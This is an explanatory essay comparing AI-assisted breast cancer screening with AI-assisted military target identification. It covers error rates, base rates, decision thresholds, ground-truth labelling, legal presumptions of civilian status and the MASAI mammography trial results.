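# Human-AI interdependence in cancer screening and military target identification

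## Cancer screening and target identification as prediction tasks

Cancer screening means examining people without symptoms to find tumours early. Military target identification means establishing whether an armed force may attack a person, vehicle or building. In both fields, software now makes part of an estimate that people used to make alone, and people decide what to do about it. The people and the software are interdependent, meaning that the quality of each one's work depends on what the other does. The software depends on people to label the examples it is trained on, set the score at which it flags a case and correct it later. People's decisions depend on what the software shows them, how it ranks cases and what it leaves out.

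The estimate is a prediction because it uses the available data to guess something unknown. It need not be about the future, since the tumour is already present or absent when the X-ray is taken. Judgement is separate from prediction and involves deciding which errors are worse, what counts as a target, and whether to act.

Cancer screening and military target identification have the same form. Someone must pick a small or unknown number of true cases out of a much larger group, and a person gives the final approval. In screening, a false positive can lead to a needless biopsy and a miss to a late diagnosis. In targeting, a false positive can kill a civilian and a miss can lead to an ambush. The two jobs otherwise have little in common. A woman comes to screening voluntarily and everyone involved wants the right answer, while a person an army is looking for hides and may feed its sensors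 false information.

### From mammogram to biopsy

A mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breasts. A radiographer normally takes two views of each breast and passes the images to a reading room, where radiologists work through them in batches and mark each mammogram as normal or suspicious. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram. Some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's opinion. If the two disagree, a fixed procedure settles the result: either a third radiologist decides or the readers go over the images together. In the United States one radiologist usually reads alone.

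If suspicion remains, the clinic calls the woman back for further tests, a step known as recall. She has extra X-ray views and usually an ultrasound scan, and many women then go home with nothing found. For the others, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's finding serves as ground truth, the answer treated as correct when testing a reader or training a model.

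Women whom the readers pass as normal have no biopsy, so the programme has to wait to find out whether any of them had cancer. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, which is typically two or three years later. They are an imperfect count of misses, because some were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the screen, and some cancers that the readers did miss grow so slowly that they are only found at the next screen. The programme can still make this count because it can find the women again.

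### From objective to strike

Armed forces organise the corresponding work as a targeting cycle, the sequence of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. Each country's doctrine divides the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders first set the overall goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack. In the third phase, forces carry out the mission, which involves identifying the person or object on the spot and attacking. Finally, staff assess how effective the attack was. In practice, the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Forces attack in the third phase, but the decision to attack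 can originate in any of the first three.

Much of the prediction takes place in the second phase. In target nomination, an analyst proposes a person, object or place as a possible target, and others review the file before someone with the authority approves it. Blanchard and Bruun describe software, reportedly already in use, that generates nominations from correlations. If data on someone's daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion, the system flags that person as a potential target. As described, the software estimates how closely a person resembles suspects. The suspects themselves may not have been enemy fighters, and no test equivalent to a biopsy can confirm whether they were.

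The third phase requires a second prediction, in which a crew has to judge whether the truck on the screen is the truck on the list and who is standing near it.

The two procedures also differ in what follows a flag. A suspicious mammogram leads to a different and better test before any surgery, while a target nomination leads to a review that may bring new evidence or only re-examine the same evidence. The assessment after a strike, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, concerns the effectiveness of the attack, so a strike that destroys the wrong building could still be assessed as effective.

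### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of this software is decision support, which gives people analyses, rankings or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. Blanchard and Bruun divide its functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), forecasting (such as where enemy troops may move) and recommending (a course of action or a target). One system may do any or all of these at almost any point in the targeting cycle, though Blanchard and Bruun regard its use for setting overall goals as still mostly aspirational.

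Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It works only in the third phase. People still make general decisions in advance, such as which types of target it may attack, and the weapon applies them to particular cases. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how a false positive causes harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This distinction seems right for false positives but weaker for omissions. An officer can reject a wrongly nominated target, but she cannot act on a warning about a family in the building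 if the system never displayed one. Blanchard and Bruun themselves point out that wrong information about the presence of civilians can distort the assessment of an attack, and that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees.

The same system can support a human decision or make the decision itself, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. Whether it supports or makes the decision depends on the mode, the rules of engagement and the chain of command. Similarly, a screening program that marks a suspicious area for a radiologist is decision support. The same program makes the decision itself for some women if the clinic lets it dismiss their low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist opening them.

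### Error rates in 10,000 women

In a hypothetical screening round of 10,000 women, 60 have breast cancer. The base rate, the share of true cases among everyone examined, is therefore 0.6%.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reading flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, it finds 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. At a specificity of 98.5%, 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, about 149, get a false alarm. The clinic has 197 women to call back, and roughly one in four of them (48) has cancer.

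People tend to find that last number surprisingly low for a test with a specificity of 98.5%. The reason is that the small error rate applies to a very large group and the high success rate to a very small one. In general,

true share of flags = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)].

A negative result is far more reliable. Of the 9,803 women with a normal reading, 12 have cancer, or about one in 800.

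The example also shows why a single "accuracy" figure is a poor measure of performance on such tasks. The reading above is correct for 9,839 women, or 98.4%. A program that passed every mammogram as normal would be correct for 9,940, or 99.4%, but would find no cancer. Similarly, a claim that a targeting system is 90% accurate means little without the kinds of error it makes and the population on which it was measured. Lowering the threshold (the score above which the system flags a case) also raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the system finds more of the true cases but produces more false alarms.

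### When nobody knows the base rate

A screening programme can estimate its base rate fairly well from earlier rounds and cancer registries. Militaries usually have no equivalent data in war. The share of fighters among the men in a district, or of military vehicles among the trucks on a road, changes from week to week, and the people who could supply the figure have strong reasons to hide it. Suppose a system had the same error rates as in the mammography example and examined 10,000 vehicles.

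| Real targets among 10,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Real targets among the flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | about 5 | about 1 | about 150 | 3% |
| 60 | 48 | 12 | about 149 | 24% |
| 600 | 480 | 120 | about 141 | 77% |

The system is the same in every row, but an officer who trusted every flag would be right about one time in thirty in the first row and about three times in four in the last.

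The number of flags can indicate the base rate, with 155 flags suggesting few real targets and 621 suggesting many, but only if the error rates are known very precisely. Suppose the system flags 197 vehicles. If its specificity is 98.5%, there are probably about 60 real targets. If its specificity is 98.0%, one would expect 200 false alarms even on a road with no military vehicles, so 197 flags would be no evidence of any. To distinguish between these two specificities, testers need thousands of vehicles whose status they know for certain and which resemble the traffic where the system will work. Blanchard and Bruun list failure outside the intended environment among the known limits of military AI, along with poor battlefield data and deliberate interference by the enemy. Error rates measured on a test range therefore cannot be assumed to hold in the field.

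Sensitivity is even harder to measure in target identification, because a fighter whom the system overlooked may go home without anyone learning of the miss. In cancer screening, missed cancers come to light when the women become ill and return to a doctor.

### How the work of one depends on the work of another

Each of these error rates results from a chain of people and machines rather than a single person or program. Organisation theory has terms for such chains. James Thompson, an American sociologist, distinguished three kinds of interdependence between work units in *Organizations in Action* (1967): pooled, sequential and reciprocal. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, restate them in terms of the flow of work.

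In pooled interdependence, units contribute separately to the whole and pass no work between them. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram without seeing each other's opinion work this way, as do an analyst of intercepted calls and an analyst of aerial photographs who add separately to one target file. The benefit of pooling depends on whether the contributors make different mistakes. If each of two readers misses 12 of the 60 cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they overlook only two or three, but if they always miss the same ones, they overlook 12. If either reader's suspicion were enough for recall, and their false alarms were equally unrelated, false alarms would rise from 149 to nearly 300, which is one reason for having a procedure to settle disagreements.

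In sequential interdependence, which Victor and Blackburn call serial, work passes in one direction, and one unit's output is the next unit's input. The radiologist can only read the images that the radiographer took. A strike crew likewise works from a target that others nominated and approved, and inherits any error in the file.

In reciprocal interdependence, a unit's output returns to it through another unit. A radiologist sends a woman for a biopsy, later gets the pathologist's result, and reads the next mammogram a little differently. An analyst asks a drone operator for another pass, uses the new footage to revise the assessment, and makes another request based on the revised assessment.

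Each kind of interdependence needs its own form of coordination. In their review *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) note that pooled work only requires everybody to follow the rules, while reciprocal work needs feedback and mutual adjustment. Thompson also drew a consequence for how organisations measure performance, which Nickols (2019) summarises in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*. When an organisation knows that it does not fully understand what causes what, it judges units coordinated by rules on whether they keep the rules, and units coordinated by a schedule on whether they fill their quota. Applied to targeting, this would predict that a nomination office whose hits and misses nobody can verify is judged by the number of nominations it makes. This is a hypothesis from 1967, not a finding about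 any army, but the danger it identifies is plausible.

Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scheme only ranks types of work by interdependence, with reciprocal work highest, then sequential, then pooled. It doesn't measure how much they differ, so nobody can tell whether three pooled relations outweigh one reciprocal relation. They propose an index from 0 to 1 that measures what share of all the effects on a unit's results another unit's actions control or condition, with each effect squared before adding. In their example, a sales manager's results depend on sales volume, but the credit manager decides whether an order goes through, so the sales manager scores 1. The credit manager can avoid bad debts by her own decision and scores much lower. Dependence can therefore be unequal, which matters when someone describes a person and a program as equals.

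*AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), describes defence AI as a chain in which sensors deliver raw data, a conditioning stage cleans and labels them, algorithms extract patterns, and people turn the result into something they can use. By some accounts, it reports, conditioning takes nearly 80% of the development time. The chain as described is sequential, but it becomes reciprocal once the users' confirmations and rejections become labels for the next version of the model, because their own past decisions then shape the new flags they receive.

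In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) consider Thompson's categories relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working on the same task. They mainly criticize designing such systems by allocation, in which engineers split the job into functions and give each one to whichever party is better at it. They argue that a list of who does what, taken literally, assumes away the problem of coordination. They want designers to start with how the parties depend on each other. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that one party lacks something the task requires, while others are soft, meaning that one party could manage alone but does better with a warning or a second look. They observe that good teams often differ from great ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

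Meeting one dependency can also create another. For example, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's missing sight, but the person then has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a clinic that brings in software to save its radiologists time must then check whether the software still works after a change of X-ray machine.

Designers can use a table called the interdependence analysis to plan how people and machines will work together. The rows break the job into subtasks and the capacities each one requires. The columns set out alternative arrangements, each with a performer and one or more supporters. Colours grade the performer as fully capable, less than reliable, insufficient or incapable. A second set of colours shows whether a supporter's help is impossible, indispensable, good for reliability or good for efficiency. For a mammogram, one row might be noticing a faint cluster of white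 specks, which the radiologist can do but not every time, and the model could make her more reliable. Another might be recognising the scar of an old operation, where a model that receives only the images may need the radiologist's knowledge of the patient. The designer then reverses the roles and fills in the table again. The relationships worth supporting lead to three requirements. Each party must be able to see what it needs to know about the other (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence it (directability). The radiologist, for example, might need to see where the model found something, know which kinds of image it tends to fail on, and be able to overrule it.

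The table has a colour for help that is impossible but none for help that makes the performer worse, such as a confident but wrong flag. The main demonstration was a robotics competition with disaster-response tasks, which are quite different from the work of a reading room or a targeting cell, so the argument carries over better than the evidence. Koon (2025), writing from a Californian medical group, makes the same argument about current AI in *A Beautiful Mind*, which is also a position paper. Koon argues that whether the person or the machine is better suited to a task can change with the situation, the risks and how reliable each is on the day, so a fixed division of labour will sometimes be wrong.

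Johnson and colleagues call the software a teammate, but one can accept the argument without doing so. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues deliberately avoid words like "partner" because such words imply intentions and accountability that a program does not have. They instead describe eight aspects of how clinicians and algorithms can combine, including who controls whom, how far their tasks overlap and in what order they contribute. The order can change their relation even when the division of tasks stays the same. A radiologist who commits to an opinion before seeing the model's score gives an independent reading, but if she sees the score first, her reading depends on it.

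## Where judgement enters a prediction

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model the difference between prediction and judgement. They treat recent progress in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. They use "judgement" narrowly, to mean finding out how good or bad each possible result of an action would be.

In their model, a decision-maker has to choose an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A signal s, such as a scan or a model's score, changes how probable she should think each state is. Her best choice is the action with the highest expected value:

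expected value of x = sum over all θ of [probability of θ given s × u(x, θ)].

Prediction supplies the probability of each state θ, and judgement supplies u(x, θ), the value of doing x in that state. Standard decision theory takes u as known, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody must spend time and effort working it out.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, it only needs to know that it is best to approve honest payments and refuse fraudulent ones. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In their medical example, a program rates a mass in a patient's liver as 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% likely to be malignant and 0.1% likely not to be there at all. Somebody still has to decide what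 a biopsy and doing nothing would each be worth in each of those three cases. They leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone further along the chain.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive from their model, that only people can do this work. They defend the assumption by pointing out that no AI could work out what people value, except in simple experiments in closed environments. This was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, since language models can make passable guesses at people's preferences. But a guess at what a patient would prefer is another prediction, and someone still has to decide whether her preference should determine what is done.

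### Why cheaper prediction could make people more important

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that machines can replace human prediction, but a prediction is only useful if there are good data to make it from and someone has judged what to do with it. Demand for good data and judgement should therefore rise as prediction gets cheaper, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper and they buy more of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expanded the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

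Goldfarb and Lindsay base part of their case on history. Machines first took over much of the movement and firing in warfare, and digital networks later took over much of the collection and distribution of data. Each time, people had more to do in other tasks. Smaller forces with guided weapons, for example, needed more complicated command and larger headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the same as AI takes over part of the interpretation.

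Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect the enemy to react. If a system becomes good at recognising one kind of target, the enemy has a reason to change tactics, corrupt the data, or present targets that are morally harder to judge. People on the same side may also disagree about the aims of the war or which limits to observe. Goldfarb and Lindsay think junior soldiers will have to make more of these decisions, because software extends what they can do and local mistakes can have political consequences.

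In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) examines eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell say make a task suitable for machine learning. They include large sets of examples with known answers, clear feedback, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. The exception is tolerance for error, since commanders accept some mistakes, though much less readily in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He also finds it ironic that if AI speeds up war, as is commonly claimed, the problem will change faster and the software will have less chance of keeping up.

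The argument is plausible, but it rests on economic theory and historical analogy rather than on comparisons of military units with and without AI. The economic theory also may not apply to war. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, prediction and judgement are complements only when judgement is not too difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves call judgement in war notoriously difficult.

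A greater need for judgement doesn't guarantee a greater supply. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) describes the highest form of judgement in national security as deciding what is worth killing and dying for. An officer who reviews a list of nominated targets makes much smaller judgements, far more often. Her army could give her very little time for each one, even if the quality of her judgement mattered more than ever.

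### When a machine can replace a person

Goldfarb and Lindsay think that machines can replace people in some tasks. The main condition is that someone can specify the judgement in advance, which Lindsay puts as "if X then Y". If an organisation can decide beforehand to do Y whenever X is true, and has enough data to tell whether X is true, it may be able to automate the whole decision, so that one act of judgement covers a very large number of cases.

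In medicine, some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer could build the treatment into the software and leave the doctor little to decide. Treatment for diabetes, depression or high blood pressure depends much more on the patient. For these conditions, Goldfarb and Lindsay think it best to show the prediction to a doctor and let the doctor decide.

They combine the two conditions in a table, here in slightly simplified form.

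| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judgement defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Cancer screening isn't in the table, but the decision to recall a woman seems to belong near the top left, where the goal is clear and the data are good. Programmes have large archives of mammograms, many with biopsy results, and can decide in advance how much suspicion justifies a recall. Targeting errors are in the top right, where the goal is clear but the data are poor. That placement is questionable, because people also disagree about who is a legitimate target.

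If commanders can specify their judgements in advance, they have an incentive to concentrate decisions at the top of the organisation and let machines carry them out. If they can't, more people lower down have to decide.

### Deriving the threshold

People usually specify a judgement in advance by setting a threshold. The expected-value rule determines the correct threshold in the simplest situation, where a case is either true or not and someone can either act on it or leave it alone.

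Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act on a non-case than to leave it alone. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a true case alone than to act on it. If p is the probability that the case is true, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

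which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the relative harm of the two kinds of error matters, so people have to judge how many errors of one kind would be as bad as one of the other, but they don't have to put a price on a life or a biopsy.

If a screening programme judges a missed cancer to be 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. Among 100 women who each have a 2% chance of cancer, recalling everyone would lead to 98 needless recalls on average. Recalling no one would miss two cancers on average, which count as much as 100 needless recalls, so recalling everyone is slightly better.

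A threshold of 2% is consistent with the earlier example, in which about one in four recalled women had cancer, because 2% is the lowest probability of cancer at which the clinic recalls a woman, and one in four is the average for all the women it recalls. Setting the ratio too high leads to absurd results. If a missed cancer were 200 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold would be about 0.5%. That is below the base rate of 0.6% in the example, so the clinic would have to recall the average woman before X-raying her.

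Suppose an army judges a wrongful strike to be 9 times as bad as a missed combatant. The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If ten men each have a 90% chance of being combatants, then on average striking all ten means one wrongful strike and striking none means nine missed combatants, which the army judges equally bad. Someone who is appalled by one wrongful strike in ten must think a wrongful strike is more than 9 times as bad as a missed combatant. A threshold of 99% would require it to be 99 times as bad.

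### Who has made the judgement

Whoever sets the threshold for flagging a case decides how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, before anyone has seen a case and perhaps without realising it. Many programming tools set the threshold at a probability of 50% by default, and an engineer who leaves it there treats the two errors as equally bad. A radiologist who sees only the flagged mammograms cannot correct this for a woman whose predicted probability of cancer is 30%, because hers is not among them.

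The right threshold also depends on what a nomination leads to. If it leads only to an hour of checking by an analyst, a low threshold makes sense, because a false alarm wastes only that hour. The same threshold would be indefensible for a strike. But if the analyst has no new evidence and approves whatever the system nominates, the threshold for checking in effect becomes the threshold for attacking, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

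The formula also requires p to be a real probability, and a model's score may not be one. For example, engineers might tune a system on a road where half the vehicles are military, so that 90% of the vehicles with a score of 90% really are military. If the army then moves the system to a road where only one vehicle in ten is military, and both kinds of vehicle look the same as before, the odds that a vehicle with that score is military fall from 9:1 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. An army that keeps its threshold at 90% will then be acting, without having decided to, as if a wrongful strike were no worse than a missed target.

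### Five AI tools at one hospital

Judgement also enters when people label the examples used to train and test a model. They have to decide what counts as a true case, which has so far been treated as agreed. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 at a large US hospital, which they call Urbanside, watching managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

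Two of the tools assessed possible breast cancers, one on mammograms and the other on ultrasound images. A third sorted chest X-rays by urgency, a fourth estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, and a fifth outlined brain tumours. The managers first looked at each tool's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The mammography tool had a reported AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than that of radiologists. Because AUC covers all possible thresholds, it does not show which errors a hospital will get at the threshold it uses.

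The managers then ran pilot studies, and all five tools disappointed them. One manager complained that the outline of a brain tumour included half the scalp. To find out why, they began to examine where the "right answers" had come from.

The developers of the mammography tool had used biopsy results as the correct answers. For the ultrasound tool, the correct answer was a pathology result or, without a biopsy, a doctor's diagnosis a year later. For the chest X-rays it was the opinion of four radiologists, and for bone age the average opinion of three. Urbanside's managers knew that radiologists often disagree about the same image, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. A high AUC against expert opinion therefore shows that a model's output agrees with the opinions of certain experts, but not that those opinions were right.

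The managers also found that the radiologists who labelled the mammography cases had not seen the women's earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a model that was given only the current images. In ordinary practice, however, radiologists regard failing to compare old and new images as malpractice. Since the tool's main ground truth was biopsy results, the omission probably matters most for the claim that the tool outperformed radiologists, who may have been at a disadvantage.

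The hospital's own tests had a similar weakness. For most of the breast cases in the pilots, the managers used one radiologist's opinion as the correct answer, adding pathology results or a three-month follow-up where they had them. This meant checking the mammography tool, which was trained on biopsies, against a less reliable standard. One manager said the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. The disappointing results therefore don't establish that the breast tools were bad. One hospital's experience with software from 2019 is also weak evidence of how accurate current models are, although the problem with the labels doesn't depend on the software's age.

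One change of label was purely a matter of judgement. The chest tool classed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, as abnormal and moved those patients up the queue. The managers decided to relabel it as normal for their own purposes, because they did not consider an enlarged heart a reason to read one patient's X-ray before another's. They did not dispute the tool's ability to recognise the condition.

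The managers took the chest, bone-age and brain-tumour tools further and were undecided about the two breast tools. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this, since the bone-age and brain-tumour tools had some of the least certain ground truth. The managers considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it. They could tolerate false alarms from the chest tool because a radiologist would still read every X-ray. They were comparing the consequences of errors, much as the threshold formula requires, but without putting numbers on them.

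### Who counts as a combatant

A biopsy can usually show whether a lump is cancer. But the label "cancer" covers both tumours that would kill a woman and tumours that would never harm her, so choosing to train a model on that label involves a judgement about what screening is for.

The label "combatant" is less certain and more disputed. It combines a question of fact (what does this man do?) with a question of law and policy (does doing it make him a legitimate target?). Suppose a training set contains 100 armed fighters and 300 drivers, cooks and clerks who work for the same organisation, and an analyst labels all 400 as members. If the resulting system finds both groups equally easily, and 90% of the men it flags belong to the organisation, only about 23 of every 100 flagged men will be fighters. An officer who believed she was applying a 90% threshold for fighters would be badly mistaken,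 even though the system performed as its developers claimed.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts continue to make the final decision where knowledge is highly uncertain. This is sensible for a radiologist who can order another scan or consult a colleague. It helps less in targeting if the experts who review the flags share the assumptions of the people who wrote the labels. Checking the labels later against what actually happened would be better, but this is possible only if someone investigates.

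### What goes in and what appears on the screen

People also exercise judgement when they choose the data. The ultrasound tool at Urbanside received two cropped images of each lump, and the managers objected that it did not use important clinical information about the patient. A targeting system that compares a man's habits with those of suspects may have no information about why he has them. By choosing its data, the developers have decided which innocent explanations it can take into account.

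How a tool displays its results is also a design choice. The mammography tool circled lesions it classed as malignant and gave the whole image a score, while the ultrasound tool put each lump into one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant, and showed a confidence level. The boundaries between categories are thresholds too. A doctor who sees "33.3% likely to be malignant" can apply her own view, or the patient's, of how bad each error would be. By the formula, she would leave the liver mass alone only if a missed cancer were less than twice as bad as a needless biopsy. She can't make that calculation if the screen shows only the word "suspicious".

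Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for some of this. They want soldiers to be able to see a system's predictions and assess the data behind them, and they expect people to choose which data to collect and what to predict. So prediction and judgement still involve different kinds of question, but people make judgements before the machine predicts as well as after. By the time a probability appears on the screen, several people whom the viewer may never have met have already judged what to count, what to measure and what to show.

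### The presumption of civilian status

A lawyer might object to deriving a strike threshold from the consequences of errors. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. On this view, the person keeps civilian protection until the doubt is gone, and a commander may not trade that protection against the benefits of a strike.

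The objection has force because the formula protects people less as the target becomes more valuable, and such a rule is hardly a presumption of civilian status. Suppose an army is hunting a senior enemy commander and judges that missing him would be 9 times as bad as a wrongful strike. The formula then lowers the threshold to 10%, which allows the army to attack a man who is 90% likely to be someone else.

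A military force can almost never be certain of a person's status. Any force that attacks people will therefore attack some whose status is in doubt, so it applies some threshold of doubt, even if nobody writes it down. The United Kingdom recognised this when it ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It declared that it understood the presumption of civilian status to apply only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment, but it did not define how much doubt is substantial.

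Both sides can be right, because a threshold need not come from a trade-off. A criminal court convicts without complete certainty, but it doesn't accept weaker evidence for a worse crime. An army could likewise set a minimum probability that a target's value cannot lower, and use the cost formula only to raise it. An attack above that minimum would still have to meet the other legal rules, including those on harm to bystanders.

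The formula also leaves out the option of looking again. In screening, recall provides that second look, which is one reason a programme can accept a threshold as low as 2%. A drone crew may be able to wait for a better view, at the risk of losing the target, and doubt about a person's status is a reason to wait. If the army hasn't said how much doubt is too much, each crew must decide for itself when to stop looking. Two crews with the same footage could then reach opposite decisions, and a later investigator would have no agreed standard for judging either one wrong.

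## How AI divides the reading of mammograms

A screening programme can use a mammography model in several ways. The model can mark suspicious areas for the radiologist. Its score can determine whether one or two radiologists read a scan (here, all the X-ray images from one visit). It can replace the second radiologist, or send back scans for review after a radiologist has passed them as normal. It can also be the only reader of low-scoring scans. These arrangements differ in what the radiologist knows when she decides and in which mistakes would go uncaught. Programmes can combine them, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

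### Marks on the image

Programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms are much older than today's models. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a British test of one such program. The reader first examined the X-rays and wrote down anything abnormal, so the first opinion was independent of the program. The reader then called up the program's marks and looked again at the marked areas. The readers had trained for two months, partly to learn to dismiss false marks. The share of cancers in their practice sets fell from 25% to 5%, still about eight times the base rate in the earlier example of 10,000 women.

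People hoped that one reader with computer marks could replace two readers. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading in mammography screening?* found only one comparison good enough to use, with 28,204 women in the British programme. One reader with marks found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Both arrangements found 170 of the 227 cancers detected in total, and each found 28 or 29 that the other missed.

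When one person reads mammograms alone, using a program that marks suspicious areas, nobody else is there to catch a cancer that both she and the program miss, or to correct her if she dismisses a correct mark. Accepting a false mark does less harm, because the patient is recalled for further tests.

### One reader or two

In triage, a model's score determines how much human attention a scan gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a model called Transpara scored every scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see every scan's score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on the suspicious areas (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

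How much reading this saves depends on the share of scans, f, that still get two readers. If the rest get one, the average falls from 2 readings per scan to

2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f,

which is a cut of (1 − f) ÷ 2. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the comparison group, or 44.2% fewer. That implies an f of about 12%.

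This calculation leaves out consensus reading. The comparison group had 2.07 readings per woman rather than 2, presumably because some scans needed another reading after the first two. If the AI group had as many extra readings, f was closer to 8%.

The formula also limits the cut in readings to 50%, which a programme reaches when no scan gets a second reader. To save more than half of its readings, a programme has to leave some scans without any human reader.

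When only one radiologist reads a low-scoring scan, nobody is left to catch a cancer she misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* indicates how many cancers face this risk. In this retrospective study, version 1.7 of the model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so under triage about one in eight of them would have had one reader instead of two. It gave the top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which had slipped through screening. The newer version 2.1 raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%). With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would get a single reader under triage, and she may well look less carefully because she would see a score below the top level next to the image.

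### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The women and the radiographers didn't know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. A first safety check, after about 80,000 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, above the researchers' minimum acceptable rate of 3 per 1,000, and the trial continued. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

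| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found cancer at a 29% higher rate in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms rose very little, since the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers.

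The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI-supported reading to the rate in the other group was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, just meets that condition. But the interval also includes a ratio of 1, so the trial did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

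The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation because more than two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. With 93 interval cancers, as in the other group, it would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

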